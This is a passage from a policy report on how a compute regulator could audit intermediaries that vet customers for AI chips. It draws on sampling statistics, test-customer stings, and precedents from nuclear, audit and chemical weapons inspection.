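- D is the number of false items that the inspector wants to be able to detect.
- β (beta) is the chance of missing them all that the inspector is willing to accept, for example 0.05 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If an inspector checks n items out of N at random, any particular false item escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all D false items escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

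The approximation slightly overstates the sample needed, because each false item the sample misses leaves fewer unchecked places for the next. Krieger and Burr, both IAEA statisticians, found that the exact calculation never needs more checks than the approximation and saves at most three in the cases that matter for nuclear inspection.

The Agency has long published guidance on such samples. The third volume of its statistical manual for inspectors (IAEA, 1982) covers sample sizes for tests that an item either passes or fails. According to its introduction, the earlier volumes gave step-by-step recipes without explaining their assumptions, and people had misapplied the methods. John Jaech, a statistician at Exxon Nuclear who had worked on the manual, then explained the basis of its formulas to other specialists in *Sample Size Determination for the Variables Tester in the Attributes Mode*,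 which covers both the pass-or-fail test and a more precise one.

The lax intermediary issues 3,960 clearances, of which 40 are false. With β at 0.05, its fortieth root is about 0.928, so n is 3,960 × (1 − 0.928), or 286 customers. (The exact calculation gives 285.) At five hours each, that is 1,430 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

The formula assumes that re-checkers recognise every false clearance in their sample. If they recognise only 60% of them, 286 checks give about an 83% chance of finding at least one, and the regulator would need about 476 checks to get back to 95%.

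One find does not show that the intermediary is lax, because the careful one makes mistakes too. With 8 false clearances among 3,928, a sample of 286 would include at least one of them about 45% of the time. The regulator has to look at the number of finds:

| 286 re-checks that recognise every false clearance | Careful | Lax | Corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False clearances in the year | 8 | 40 | 12 |
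| Average number found | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of finding at least one | 45% | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of finding at least three | 2% | 56% | 5% |

If the regulator acted on three finds or more, it would wrongly accuse the careful intermediary about once in 60 years, but it would miss the lax one in nearly half of all years. Waiting for a second year's sample helps, because the lax intermediary would then have four or more finds in total about 84% of the time, and the careful one about 2.5%.

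Re-performance is a slow and expensive way to discover laxness, which an inspector could find by reading five files. It is more useful for estimating how many barred customers are using the data centres, which reading files cannot show. The estimate is still rough, because three finds in 286 would be consistent with anything from about 9 to 120 false clearances among the 3,960.

Regulators also need to word their conclusions carefully when a sample turns up no false clearances. According to guidance for plant inspectors published by the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level, at a stated confidence. If 286 re-checks all agreed with the intermediary, the regulator could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 40 of its clearances were false, provided that the re-checkers can recognise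 a false clearance. Plant inspectors also require higher confidence when the possible harm is greater, commonly 99% for plants that will go in the ground and 80 to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers.

### The four sold clearances

Random re-checks are much weaker against the corrupt intermediary's 4 sold clearances. A sample of 286 from its 3,932 clearances has about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the regulator would need about 2,070 re-checks, which would take over 10,000 hours, half the time that all the intermediary's own vetting takes. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, the regulator would re-check 786 clearances and have a 59% chance of including at least one that was sold.

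If the intermediary sells four clearances every year and the regulator re-checks 286 customers every year, the chance of drawing at least one of the sold clearances reaches 95% after ten years. Much of the damage will have happened by then, but a vetter deciding whether to take a bribe has to consider the risk of being caught over a whole career.

If the sample includes a clearance that was sold, the regulator still has to tell it apart from an honest mistake. How the re-checkers found the problem can help. In Mr Tan's case, if they needed a week and a source that the intermediary never had, the intermediary was probably deceived. If an ordinary registry extract named the Shenzhen parent, and the intermediary had signed a statement that it obtained that extract, it is much harder to believe that the intermediary was deceived. A vetter at a lax intermediary may simply never have ordered the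 extract, but if the intermediary's other files are thorough, bribery becomes a serious possibility.

### Checking the risky customers first

A regulator is much more likely to find a sold clearance if it concentrates its re-checks on high-risk cases. Suppose that 200 of the corrupt intermediary's clearances are high-risk, such as those for private companies with foreign parents that want more than 1,000 chips, and that all 4 sold clearances are among them. If the regulator uses half of its 286 re-checks, 143, on this group, it has over a 99% chance of finding at least one sold clearance. For a 95% chance, 106 re-checks would be enough.

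This result depends on the sold clearances being in the high-risk group, and a corrupt vetter can keep them out by misreporting the register's risk fields. If all four sold clearances are among the other 3,732, the remaining 143 re-checks have only about a 14% chance of finding one, compared with 26% for an evenly spread sample. Sorting by risk therefore helps a vetter who does this, unless the regulator can check the sorting.

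Some of the fields are easy to check from outside. The provider's bills show how many chips the customer rents, and a re-checker can see in a minute whether a company the register describes as listed is on a stock exchange. So a corrupt vetter would have to find buyers who really look harmless, who may be scarce, and keep every one of them out of the risky group. If even one of the four stays in it, the 286 re-checks have about a 75% chance of finding a sold clearance.

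The calculation also assumes that the re-checkers recognise every sold clearance they re-check. If they recognise only 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one among the 200 falls from over 99% to about 89%.

The nuclear inspectors' method for choosing D suggests another way to sort. They do not know how many items a country has falsified, so they calculate how many it would have to falsify to obtain a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a weapon. A compute regulator could similarly calculate how many false clearances it would take to exceed the US licensing threshold of 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s.

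| Clearances in the group | Chips per customer | False clearances needed (D) | Re-checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 250 | 4 | 53 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 76 | 116 |

The regulator might as well re-check all 20 of the largest customers, but re-checking about 4% of the smallest is enough. These figures apply if the barred customers are working together, or at least count towards one total.

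The customers in each group have to be of similar size. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) points out that the IAEA's formula assumes that all the items in a group weigh the same, which is rarely quite true. A cheat would prefer the heaviest items. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who takes everything from as few items as possible, so that an inspector has fewer false ones to draw. A barred group would likewise prefer one order for 5,000 chips to five for 1,000, so if a register puts both sizes in one band, "1,000 to 5,000", that band should be split for this purpose. The provider's bills would make that possible without a request to the intermediary.

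Re-performance can find only the barred customers who apply, and there are few of them in the running example. The regulator can get around this by inventing barred customers and having them apply. Rahman (2012) worked out this idea in theory, as Duflo and colleagues mention.

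## Sending test customers

A vetter who decides on 400 applications a year will get about eight from barred customers. If she approves all eight without checking them, she will probably never hear about it, because approved customers don't complain. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes that whoever hires a monitor should secretly create some violations and pay the monitor for reporting them.

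### Ann, Bob and the till

An earlier draft of the paper, Rahman (2010), uses a restaurant to explain the problem. Ann, the owner, has no time to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it every night and tell her if the money does not match the bills. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he can skip the counting. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch, he can report one every night without counting.

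Ann solves this by taking money out of the till on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Suppose counting takes Bob $5 worth of effort and Ann takes money one night in ten. She pays $6 for a correct "no mismatch" and $55 for a correct "mismatch".

| What Bob does | Pay on an ordinary night | Pay on a test night | Average per night, less effort |
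|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports the truth | $6 | $55 | $5.90 |
| Reports "no mismatch" without counting | $6 | $0 | $5.40 |
| Reports "mismatch" without counting | $0 | $55 | $5.50 |

Counting is only just Bob's best option. In Rahman's notation, the monitor's effort costs 1 and μ is the share of ordinary nights. The payments must be at least 1/μ for a correct all-clear and 1/(1 − μ) for a correct report of a violation. Here, those minimums are $5.56 and $50. If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, the second would rise to $500. Rarer tests need larger rewards, so a limit on what Ann can pay also limits how rare she can make the tests.

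Bob must also have no way to recognise a test night except by counting. If a waiter saw Ann take the money and told him, Bob could collect $55 without counting. Rahman calls this openness to collusion a notable weakness of such contracts. Ann also has to be able to prove afterwards which nights were tests, or she could cheat Bob of his pay. A compute regulator could prove which customers were tests by depositing a hash of its list with a court or an auditor before the first test customer applies.

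Under Ann's deal, Bob also loses his $6 if he reports a real theft by a waiter on a night when Ann took nothing. This does not matter in Rahman's model, because staff do not steal when they know Bob is counting. But 80 barred customers a year apply for compute however good the vetting is. The regulator should therefore pay the ordinary fee for real applicants, whatever the answer, and offer the reward only on the tests.

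Suppose vetting a customer takes five hours and costs the intermediary $300, and the regulator adds 20 test customers to the 4,000 real ones. Vetting all of them costs about $1.2 million. An intermediary that cleared everyone without checking would save that money but fail all 20 tests, while a careful one would catch about 18 of the test customers. Catching each test customer must therefore be worth at least $67,000 to the intermediary for careful vetting to be more profitable than none. The amount must be about $75,000 to also deter an intermediary from doing half the work and catching half the test customers. The prospect of losing next year's appointment could provide part of this incentive.

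The same reward would tempt an intermediary to refuse everybody, which takes no effort and catches every test customer. The regulator therefore needs to check refusals too, using methods such as re-checking refused applicants, as described in the previous section, or sending a few test customers who should be accepted.

### Posing as buyers of shell companies

The largest experiment of this kind tested firms that set up companies for clients. A criminal can hide behind a shell company, which has no real business, if nobody recorded who owns it. International rules therefore require that the authorities be able to find the owner, which in practice they can do only if the firm that set up the company asked for identity papers. Like an intermediary that relies on clearance fees, these firms lose money when they refuse a client.

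For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm required. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a passport or similar document. The other 52% include outright refusals. Some 22% of all replies asked for no identification at all. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), which gives a slightly smaller total of emails, reports that only about a quarter of the replies asked for certified papers.

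The researchers assigned the client profiles at random, so they could measure how firms responded to risk. The ordinary client came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway. One risky client worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and another worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. A further version of the ordinary client offered to pay extra for confidentiality. These are the results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms:

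| Response, as a share of emails sent | Ordinary client | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk | Offer to pay extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified identification | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% | 17.6% |
| Asked for none | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 12.3% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 49.9% |

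Firms were supposed to examine risky clients more closely. They answered the corruption-risk client less often, but those that answered treated him much like the ordinary client. 33% of them asked him for certified papers, compared with 34% for the ordinary client. The suspected-terrorist client found it harder to get an anonymous company. Offering extra money reduced demands for certified papers but did not increase the number of firms that asked for nothing.

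To test whether firms that didn't reply were avoiding a suspicious client, the researchers sent a harmless enquiry to those that had ignored every earlier email. About nine in ten ignored that too, which suggests that most weren't reacting to suspicion. A regulator testing an intermediary needs a similar baseline, because it can't interpret a refusal rate without knowing how the same vetters treat ordinary applicants.

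Despite the reputation of tax havens, a client had to approach about 25 firms there on average before one offered an untraceable company, compared with about 8 in rich countries. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter rules, the share of emails that brought an offer without any identification had risen from 8.7% to 10%. The list of firms had also changed, so the increase may not be meaningful, but there was no clear improvement.

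These figures describe only what firms wrote in emails. The researchers never bought a company, and some firms might still have asked for a passport before accepting payment.

### Fictitious applicants from the US government

Official testers can go further. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials several times. *Nuclear Security* describes how GAO investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented an empty unit for each, and applied for licences to hold a quantity of material just below the threshold for a more dangerous category. They did nothing to make the units look like working businesses.

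The nuclear regulator had already told its officials to visit unknown applicants before granting a licence. These visits stopped two of GAO's applications. On the third visit, the official accepted the GAO investigators' assurances without examining important parts of the business, and the company got its licence. GAO then placed separate orders and obtained sellers' commitments for enough material in total to reach the more dangerous category. A barred compute customer could split its order across data centres in the same way.

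One success in three attempts is consistent with a miss rate anywhere between 1% and 91%. The test proved that a fictitious company could get a licence, but it was too small to estimate how often that would happen.

Later, the investigators skipped the licensing officials. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that they forged licences, ordered radioactive material from two sellers and paid for it. They refused delivery when the packages arrived, so the material stayed with the shipper or seller throughout. GAO recommended requiring sellers to confirm such licences with the authorities. The nuclear regulator agreed in principle and drafted a rule, but its commissioners could not reach a decision on it in March 2024. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in March 2026.

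The most recent tests concern subsidised health insurance. According to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), the federal marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants that investigators submitted in October 2024. For 2025 the investigators used 20 identities, and 18 still had cover in September. GAO warns that these results cannot be generalised to everyone who enrols. The identities were designed to look for weak points, so they are not a fair sample of real applicants.

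### Twenty applicants and an alarm

To estimate an intermediary's miss rate, a compute regulator has to send it enough test customers, and they must be about as hard to detect as real barred customers. Suppose the regulator sends 20 to each intermediary in a year. On average, the careful intermediary, with a 10% miss rate, will clear 2, and the lax one, with a 50% miss rate, will clear 10. The regulator also has to decide how many clearances should raise an alarm.

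| Alarm if the intermediary clears at least | Careful: chance of a false alarm | Lax: chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 of 20 | 13% | 99.9% |
| 6 of 20 | 1% | 98% |
| 8 of 20 | 0.04% | 87% |

Six is a sensible threshold. It would wrongly flag the careful intermediary about once in 90 years and still catch the lax one almost every time, whereas punishing a single mistake would mean accusing the careful intermediary in most years. With only ten test customers and a threshold of four, false alarms would be about as rare, but the lax intermediary would go undetected in one year out of six. A partial decline is harder to detect, even with 20 test customers. If the careful intermediary's miss rate rose to 25%, it would reach the threshold of six in only 38% of years.

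By comparison, 286 random re-checks gave the regulator a 56% chance of finding three or more of the lax intermediary's false clearances. Test customers are more efficient because all of them should be refused, while a random clearance is nearly always correct.

The results also help the regulator interpret the number of refusals. If the careful intermediary refuses 72 real applicants and catches 90% of barred ones, then about 80 barred people applied (72 ÷ 0.9) and it cleared about 8 of them. The lax one refuses 40 and catches half, which also gives 80. The estimate for the careful intermediary is rough, because clearing 2 of 20 test customers is consistent with a miss rate from about 1% to 32%, which would mean between 1 and 33 false clearances. It also assumes that everyone the intermediary refused was barred.

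The calculation gives the wrong answer for the corrupt intermediary, which refuses 68 real applicants and, like the careful one, catches 90% of the test customers. The regulator would infer that about 76 barred customers applied and about 8 got through. The true figures are 80 and 12, because the calculation misses the four who paid.

### Whether a test customer may offer a bribe

A corrupt vetter refuses strangers who have not paid her, so ordinary test customers will never expose her. To expose her, a test customer would have to offer money.

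Police have run similar tests. Rahman quotes an account of American police departments that left money in illegally parked cars to test tow-truck drivers already accused of stealing. Investigators also set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would demand payment for protection. A test customer could likewise create an opportunity and wait, by asking whether there is any way to resolve a problem with its application and letting the vetter name a price. Offering a reluctant vetter ever larger sums would be unfair and might produce a crime that would not otherwise have happened. In American criminal law, it could also give her a defence of entrapment.

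The regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring vetters to report every offer of money within, say, two days. A test customer then makes a modest offer, and the vetter fails if she does not report it, even if she refuses the money. An honest vetter can pass easily, but a corrupt one cannot safely ignore offers from strangers, because any of them might be from the regulator. If the regulator makes ten offers a year and the four real buyers make one each, a vetter who accepts four of the 14 at random has a 1 in 1,001 chance of avoiding every test.

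But she would deal with people whom a previous buyer had vouched for, and the regulator would find it very hard to get such an introduction. Rahman identifies this weakness, since the briber and the vetter can share information that defeats the test. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models guards who watch one another, care only about money and can strike corrupt bargains with the next guard in the chain. It reaches a bleaker result, that no one guards anything unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Some real vetters, though, would report a colleague out of conscience or dislike. So offers of bribes probably work best at making corruption more awkward, by forcing vetters to deal only with a small circle of people they trust.

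### Inventing a believable customer

A test customer has to be a believable applicant. One company-formation agent told researchers that a Google email account marked the writer as a "poser". A test customer posing as a firm that needs 1,000 chips would also need a registered company, a bank account, a technical plan and someone who can discuss the plan by phone.

Each test customer also needs a flaw that a careful vetter could find. If the disguise were perfect, every intermediary would clear the customer and the test would show nothing. Before sending the application, the regulator should write down what is wrong and which check would reveal it. For example, application 3,107 might come from a Singapore company that claims to rent for its own use. Its technical director, if asked, would describe a model that only makes sense for a client in Shenzhen. If the intermediary clears the application,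 an inspector can check the file to see whether anyone asked the director about the model. The regulator could give other applicants a payment from an unexplained source, or an ownership chart that disagrees with the company registry.

The result depends largely on the mix of flaws. If all 20 showed on the applicant's own chart, even the lax intermediary would catch them. The regulator can model the test customers on barred customers discovered earlier, and should send the same mix to every intermediary so that at least the comparison is fair.

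Vetters will try to recognise the test companies. Suppose the lax intermediary notices that ten of the 20 companies use the same formation agent and refuses them all. It will clear about five of the other ten, and its chance of setting off the alarm falls from 98% to 38%. So the companies should have different founding dates, addresses, agents and writing styles, and some should be old enough to have filed accounts.

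The regulator must also retire each identity after use. An intermediary that has refused a company will remember it, and if the intermediaries share hashed registration numbers, as suggested earlier, the others will recognise it too. Three intermediaries with 20 tests each would use 60 identities a year. Findley and colleagues waited at least three months before approaching the same firm again, and used a different identity each time. To make identities last until the end of the year, the regulator could withhold individual results until then and give each intermediary its total. It would also have to reveal the test applications then, so that the intermediary could dispute any that had no discoverable flaw.

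### Who must know, and what the law must allow

The provider's sales staff should not know which applicants are tests, because they might warn the intermediary in order to stay on good terms with it. The nuclear regulator learned of GAO's forged licences only after the test. NJDEP's *GAO finds vulnerabilities in security of Radioactive Materials*, a notice from New Jersey's environment department, states that investigators began setting up five shell companies in 2020 and informed the nuclear regulator in March 2022.

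A compute regulator could limit access to the list of test customers to two or three officials, and give each test customer a letter of authority to show if somebody calls the police. Once the intermediary clears a test customer, that customer should withdraw within a day or two, before the provider reserves 1,000 chips that a real customer wanted. Those officials also have to remove the tests from the register before anyone compares refusals across intermediaries, since 18 extra refusals at one and 10 at another would distort the comparison.

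Findley and colleagues stopped before signing any legal documents, because signing them in a false name would have been a criminal offence. Vetting involves such documents, so a regulator's testers need a law that permits them to submit false statements. That law would not protect them abroad, where listing an invented shareholder in a company registry may also be a crime. It is safer to register real companies, as the same researchers did when they approached banks for accounts. (*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks also distinguished little, if at all, between risky and harmless companies.) The regulator should make consent to unannounced tests a condition of intermediaries' appointment, which removes most objections to deceiving them.

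GAO's investigators follow professional standards for inspectors general and dropped one test of imported radioactive material because of safety and security concerns. Compute testers have an easier task because they never need to use the chips.

Tests can harm real customers even if no tester takes their chips. Testers should not use an existing company's name or papers. GAO's insurance applicants, for example, used social security numbers that the government had never issued. The greater danger is that vetters learn what test customers look like and refuse everyone who resembles them. If most test customers are young Singapore companies with Chinese-born directors, a vetter who wants a good score will turn away honest firms of that description. The researchers' terrorism profile relied on nationality and religious charity work, which would be a bad model for regulators. Test customers should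 be suspicious because of something they did or hid, and the regulator should also send some blameless applicants from the same places.

### What test customers cannot measure

Test customers only measure how vetters treat the kinds of applicants the regulator can invent. A foreign government that wants compute badly enough can build a company with five years of accounts, genuine employees and a director who believes he owns it. If the regulator cannot afford to imitate that, its estimated miss rate will understate how often vetters miss the customers who matter most.

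Sending test customers also tests only the decision on the day of application. An intermediary that catches all 20 may never recheck the 3,928 customers it has cleared, even if their owners change. To test that, the regulator would need an invented customer that passes honestly, stays for a year and then changes hands. That customer would have to rent and pay for real chips during that time.

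## Giving inspectors limited access to confidential files

Test customers have no secrets to protect, but inspecting a real customer's file or vetting that customer again means showing their papers to someone new. The customer handed over those papers on the understanding that the government would not get them. The regulator should settle the terms of access before the first applicant signs anything, because customers who learn about inspectors only afterwards would have good reason to object.

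An intermediary with something to hide will ask for strict terms too, and it will give the same reason as an honest one, that its customers' papers are confidential. A rule that keeps an ownership chart away from a customer's rivals may also keep an inspector from noticing that the owner is in Shenzhen. The terms for a compute scheme might look like this:

| Choice | To protect the customer | To protect the check |
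|---|---|---|
| Who may look | Cleared inspectors with no ties to the customer's rivals | The intermediary neither hires nor pays them |
| Where | A reading room that papers never leave | The inspector compares each file with its hash |
| Which files | A legal limit on the number per year | Only the regulator's side chooses, and it may add files midway |
| Names | Codes instead of names at first | The inspector uncovers the names in a random part of the sample |
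| Notes and copies | Copies only of pages that show a fault | The intermediary cannot edit the notes |
| Disputes | One neutral person reads the disputed page | A deadline, after which the file fails |
| Final report | Entry numbers and results, without names | It lists what the inspector could not read |

Governments have bargained over most of these terms before, for Chinese audit files, European bank messages, Huawei's telephone equipment and suspected chemical weapons sites.

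### Who may look

Before granting a security clearance, a government checks a person's background, debts and foreign ties. This lowers the risk that an inspector will sell what they read. But the government that grants the clearance may be the one a foreign customer most wants to keep out of the files.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, face similar distrust. A member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in that country. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars nationals of either state from the inspection team. The accusing state can send an observer, who may advise the inspectors and talk to their embassy but sees only what the host allows. A compute regulator could likewise ask a third country's inspectors to read the files of foreign customers. It would need an agreement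 with that country and people there who understand ownership charts, so this is probably practical only for the largest customers.

Clearance does not remove conflicts of interest. An inspector who knows that a listed company has just ordered 5,000 chips could buy its shares or tell a competitor. The regulator could ban inspectors from holding shares in AI companies and make them wait two years before joining a rival of any customer whose file they have read, by which time the order would reveal little. Inspectors who used to work for an intermediary also need a waiting period before inspecting it, like the three years in the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme.

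Britain let the inspected company own the place where the examiners worked. The centre that examined Huawei's equipment was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belonged to the Chinese company's British subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The obvious danger was that the examiners would go easy on their owner. The government had several safeguards against this:

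- The oversight board reported every year to the National Security Adviser.
- The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited each year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.
- The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, reviewed the competence of the centre's staff.

The independence audits found little wrong. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the fifth audit had one finding, rated low, about delivering information and equipment within the agreed times. The seventh made four observations, and the Board (2021) concluded that the arrangements had worked "robustly and effectively" during 2020.

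The examination embarrassed Huawei, which is better evidence of independence. In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering and security competence, though it did not believe the Chinese state had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Huawei (2019) responded that the report attested to the absence of backdoors, meaning deliberate hidden ways in, which is a broader claim than that nobody planted the defects the examiners found.

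A compute intermediary could host inspectors in a similar way, as long as the regulator's side hires and pays them. An outside auditor could then check once a year whether the intermediary had obstructed them. Late files deserve attention even if the auditor rates the delays as minor, because a one-day delay takes up a fifth of an inspector's week on site.

### Who picks the files, and where

The PCAOB inspects accounting firms in more than 50 jurisdictions because foreign companies listed in the United States also need audits. For more than a decade, China did not let it properly inspect firms there. Chinese law restricted the transfer of audit papers out of the country, and the authorities sometimes invoked state secrecy, as American regulators complained in remarks reproduced in Mondaq's *Integrity of Financial Reporting and Foreign Issuers*. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and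 began a pilot in 2016, but the PCAOB judged the access insufficient and the pilot stalled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the audit papers before the PCAOB saw them, according to *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021). This condition was especially damaging because an official who reads the papers first learns which ones the inspectors want and can remove anything that might embarrass the government. The PCAOB had faced similar legal requirements elsewhere and had still reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities.

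China changed its position after Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which threatened to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress has since shortened this to two years (letter from the Office of Senator Rick Scott). In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it lacked complete access (PCAOB, 2021). The finding covered 15 firms that had recently signed audit reports for 191 companies, which were together worth about $1.9 trillion.

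The two governments signed a protocol in August 2022. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three conditions for complete access:

1. The PCAOB alone selects the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
2. Its staff can see complete audit papers and keep information as needed.
3. They can interview everyone who worked on the audits and take their testimony.

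China's securities regulator described the deal differently. It spoke of "thorough communications" to plan inspections, and said it would obtain and hand over the documents and take part in interviews. Congressional researchers worried that this could let China influence what was selected for inspection or slow the work. Outsiders could not tell which account was right because neither side published the text, reportedly at China's request.

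That autumn, more than 30 PCAOB staff tested the protocol during nine weeks of inspections and investigations in Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2022). They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and selected audits of types that China had previously closed to them, including audits of large state-owned enterprises.

The inspectors began with five audits. At each firm, they added one in which the firm had worked on another auditor's engagement. They then added an eighth because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. A compute inspector should have the same right to add files. For example, if application 2,317 lacks a Cayman Islands extract, the obvious next step is to open the other files with Cayman owners.

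The PCAOB reported that China had withheld and redacted nothing, and it withdrew its earlier finding. However, the Congressional Research Service had written in September that the first batch included no companies managed by the central government. Both statements may be true, since provinces own large companies too, but the most sensitive files may not have been among the eight.

In May 2023 the PCAOB published its reports on the two firms, which together held 40% of the market for auditing US-listed companies from China and Hong Kong. The PCAOB's chair told reporters that the faults were serious enough to mean the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support the companies' accounts, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The types and number of findings resembled those from first inspections in other countries, according to a PCAOB statement in CPA Practice Advisor (2023).

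Eight audits that were not chosen at random are a poor guide to the firms' other work. Even in a random sample, four deficient audits out of eight would be consistent with a true deficiency rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The SEC's chair at the time also pointed out in *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) that the decision concerned access, not audit quality.

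The access has lasted, at least formally. PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* showed no finding of obstruction in effect at the end of 2025, and the board must reconsider the question at least once a year. But suspicion has returned, and in February 2026 the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new board members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors". Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, describes this as a response to suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement. Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) quotes Atkins as calling the matter "one of the main issues" for the new board.

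Where inspectors read the papers also affects what they can find. In Hong Kong, they depended on papers sent from the mainland, and Chinese data law limits transfers even to Hong Kong. National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* describes visits to the mainland as important for keeping the system working.

For compute, a reading room at the intermediary's office keeps the papers in one place and lets the inspector question the vetter in person. The room should be private, because staff could otherwise watch which pages the inspector lingers on. A neutral office avoids that risk, and the inspector can check the papers against the deposited hashes to confirm that nothing changed in transit.

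If an intermediary is abroad, its government might forbid it to show the files to a foreign inspector. The regulator can then copy the American approach and stop accepting that intermediary's clearances after a fixed period without access. The regulator should not have to prove what the withheld files contained.

### Names, covers and redactions

The inspector can see that a document is missing without knowing the customer's name. The intermediary could replace the names in file 2,317 with codes, so that the chart shows Company A in the Netherlands, owned by Company B in Luxembourg, owned by Company C in the Cayman Islands. The inspector would still notice that the file has no extract for Company C. But without the real names, the inspector could not compare the other extracts with the public registries.

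As a compromise, the inspector can read all 60 sampled files with codes in place of names, then uncover the names in 15 of them, chosen at random. If six of the 60 contained forged extracts, the 15 would include at least one of those six about 84% of the time. The other 45 customers would stay anonymous to the inspector.

Redacting anything else is riskier, because the intermediary could hide the lines it least wants an inspector to read. China's protocol allowed no redactions. For "Restricted Data", such as personal information, it let inspectors read the full document under a "view-only" procedure, which the SEC's *Statement of Protocol* says the PCAOB has also used in other jurisdictions. View-only access protects the customer from stray copies without letting the inspected party decide what the inspector sees.

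A company can also withhold information from its auditor, so that it never enters the file. In its client alert *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022), the law firm Davis Polk expected Chinese companies to decide for themselves whether information they gave their auditors contained state secrets. An inspector can read every page of such a file and never learn what the company withheld. In a compute scheme, the vetter should have to record each document that the customer refused to provide, and the intermediary should not clear the customer without other evidence on the same point.

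Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot demand to see everything, since a site may hold unrelated military secrets. The Convention therefore uses "managed access", in which the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. But if the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. It could lift part of a cover, for instance, or let them look into a room from the doorway.

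The inspected party may also limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals or their breakdown products. Compute inspectors could do the same with a contract that contains trade secrets. The intermediary would show the contract to a neutral reader instead of giving it to the inspectors. The reader would answer one question, such as whether the contract calls for the customer to train models for a company in a restricted country.

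Under "random selective access", another of the Convention's techniques, the host limits how many buildings inspectors may enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose the corrupt intermediary marks 80 of its 4,000 files as too sensitive to open, including the four clearances it sold. If the regulator left all 80 closed, its inspectors would never see a sold clearance. If they could instead pick 20 of the 80 at random to open, they would have a 69% chance of drawing at least one, compared with 6% if they read 60 files at random from all 4,000. The intermediary would have a better chance of hiding its sold files if it left them unmarked.

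Managed access has hardly faced a real test, because by 2021 no country had ever requested a challenge inspection. Evidence would also be easier to remove during a compute inspection than during most chemical inspections, because a registry extract fits in a pocket. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the host log vehicles leaving the site from 12 hours after the team reaches the country, but inspectors may not search people on their way out.

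### What may leave the room

View-only access can leave a regulator without evidence when it later tries to punish the intermediary. Suppose an inspector reads, but does not copy, an extract in file 1,108 that names the Shenzhen parent. Six months later, the page is missing and the intermediary's lawyer suggests that the inspector misread it. The hash proves that the file has changed, but not what the page said.

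The PCAOB insisted on keeping information where it needed to. Without copies of documents, it would have had little beyond its inspectors' notes to support a later case against a firm. It tested whether it could get them by requesting one batch halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end. China delivered both on time, though the documents still came through the Chinese regulator.

The Convention's inspectors may record only facts related to the suspected violation, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Their organisation stores the detailed evidence itself, under safeguards, instead of circulating it with the report. A compute scheme could apply the same limits in four steps:

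1. The inspector writes notes in a numbered notebook, using entry numbers instead of names.
2. If a page shows a fault, the inspector and the intermediary each sign a copy of it.
3. They put the copy in a sealed envelope, or encrypt it, and deposit it with a court.
4. The court releases it only for a case about the intermediary's work, and destroys it when the deadline for bringing one has passed.

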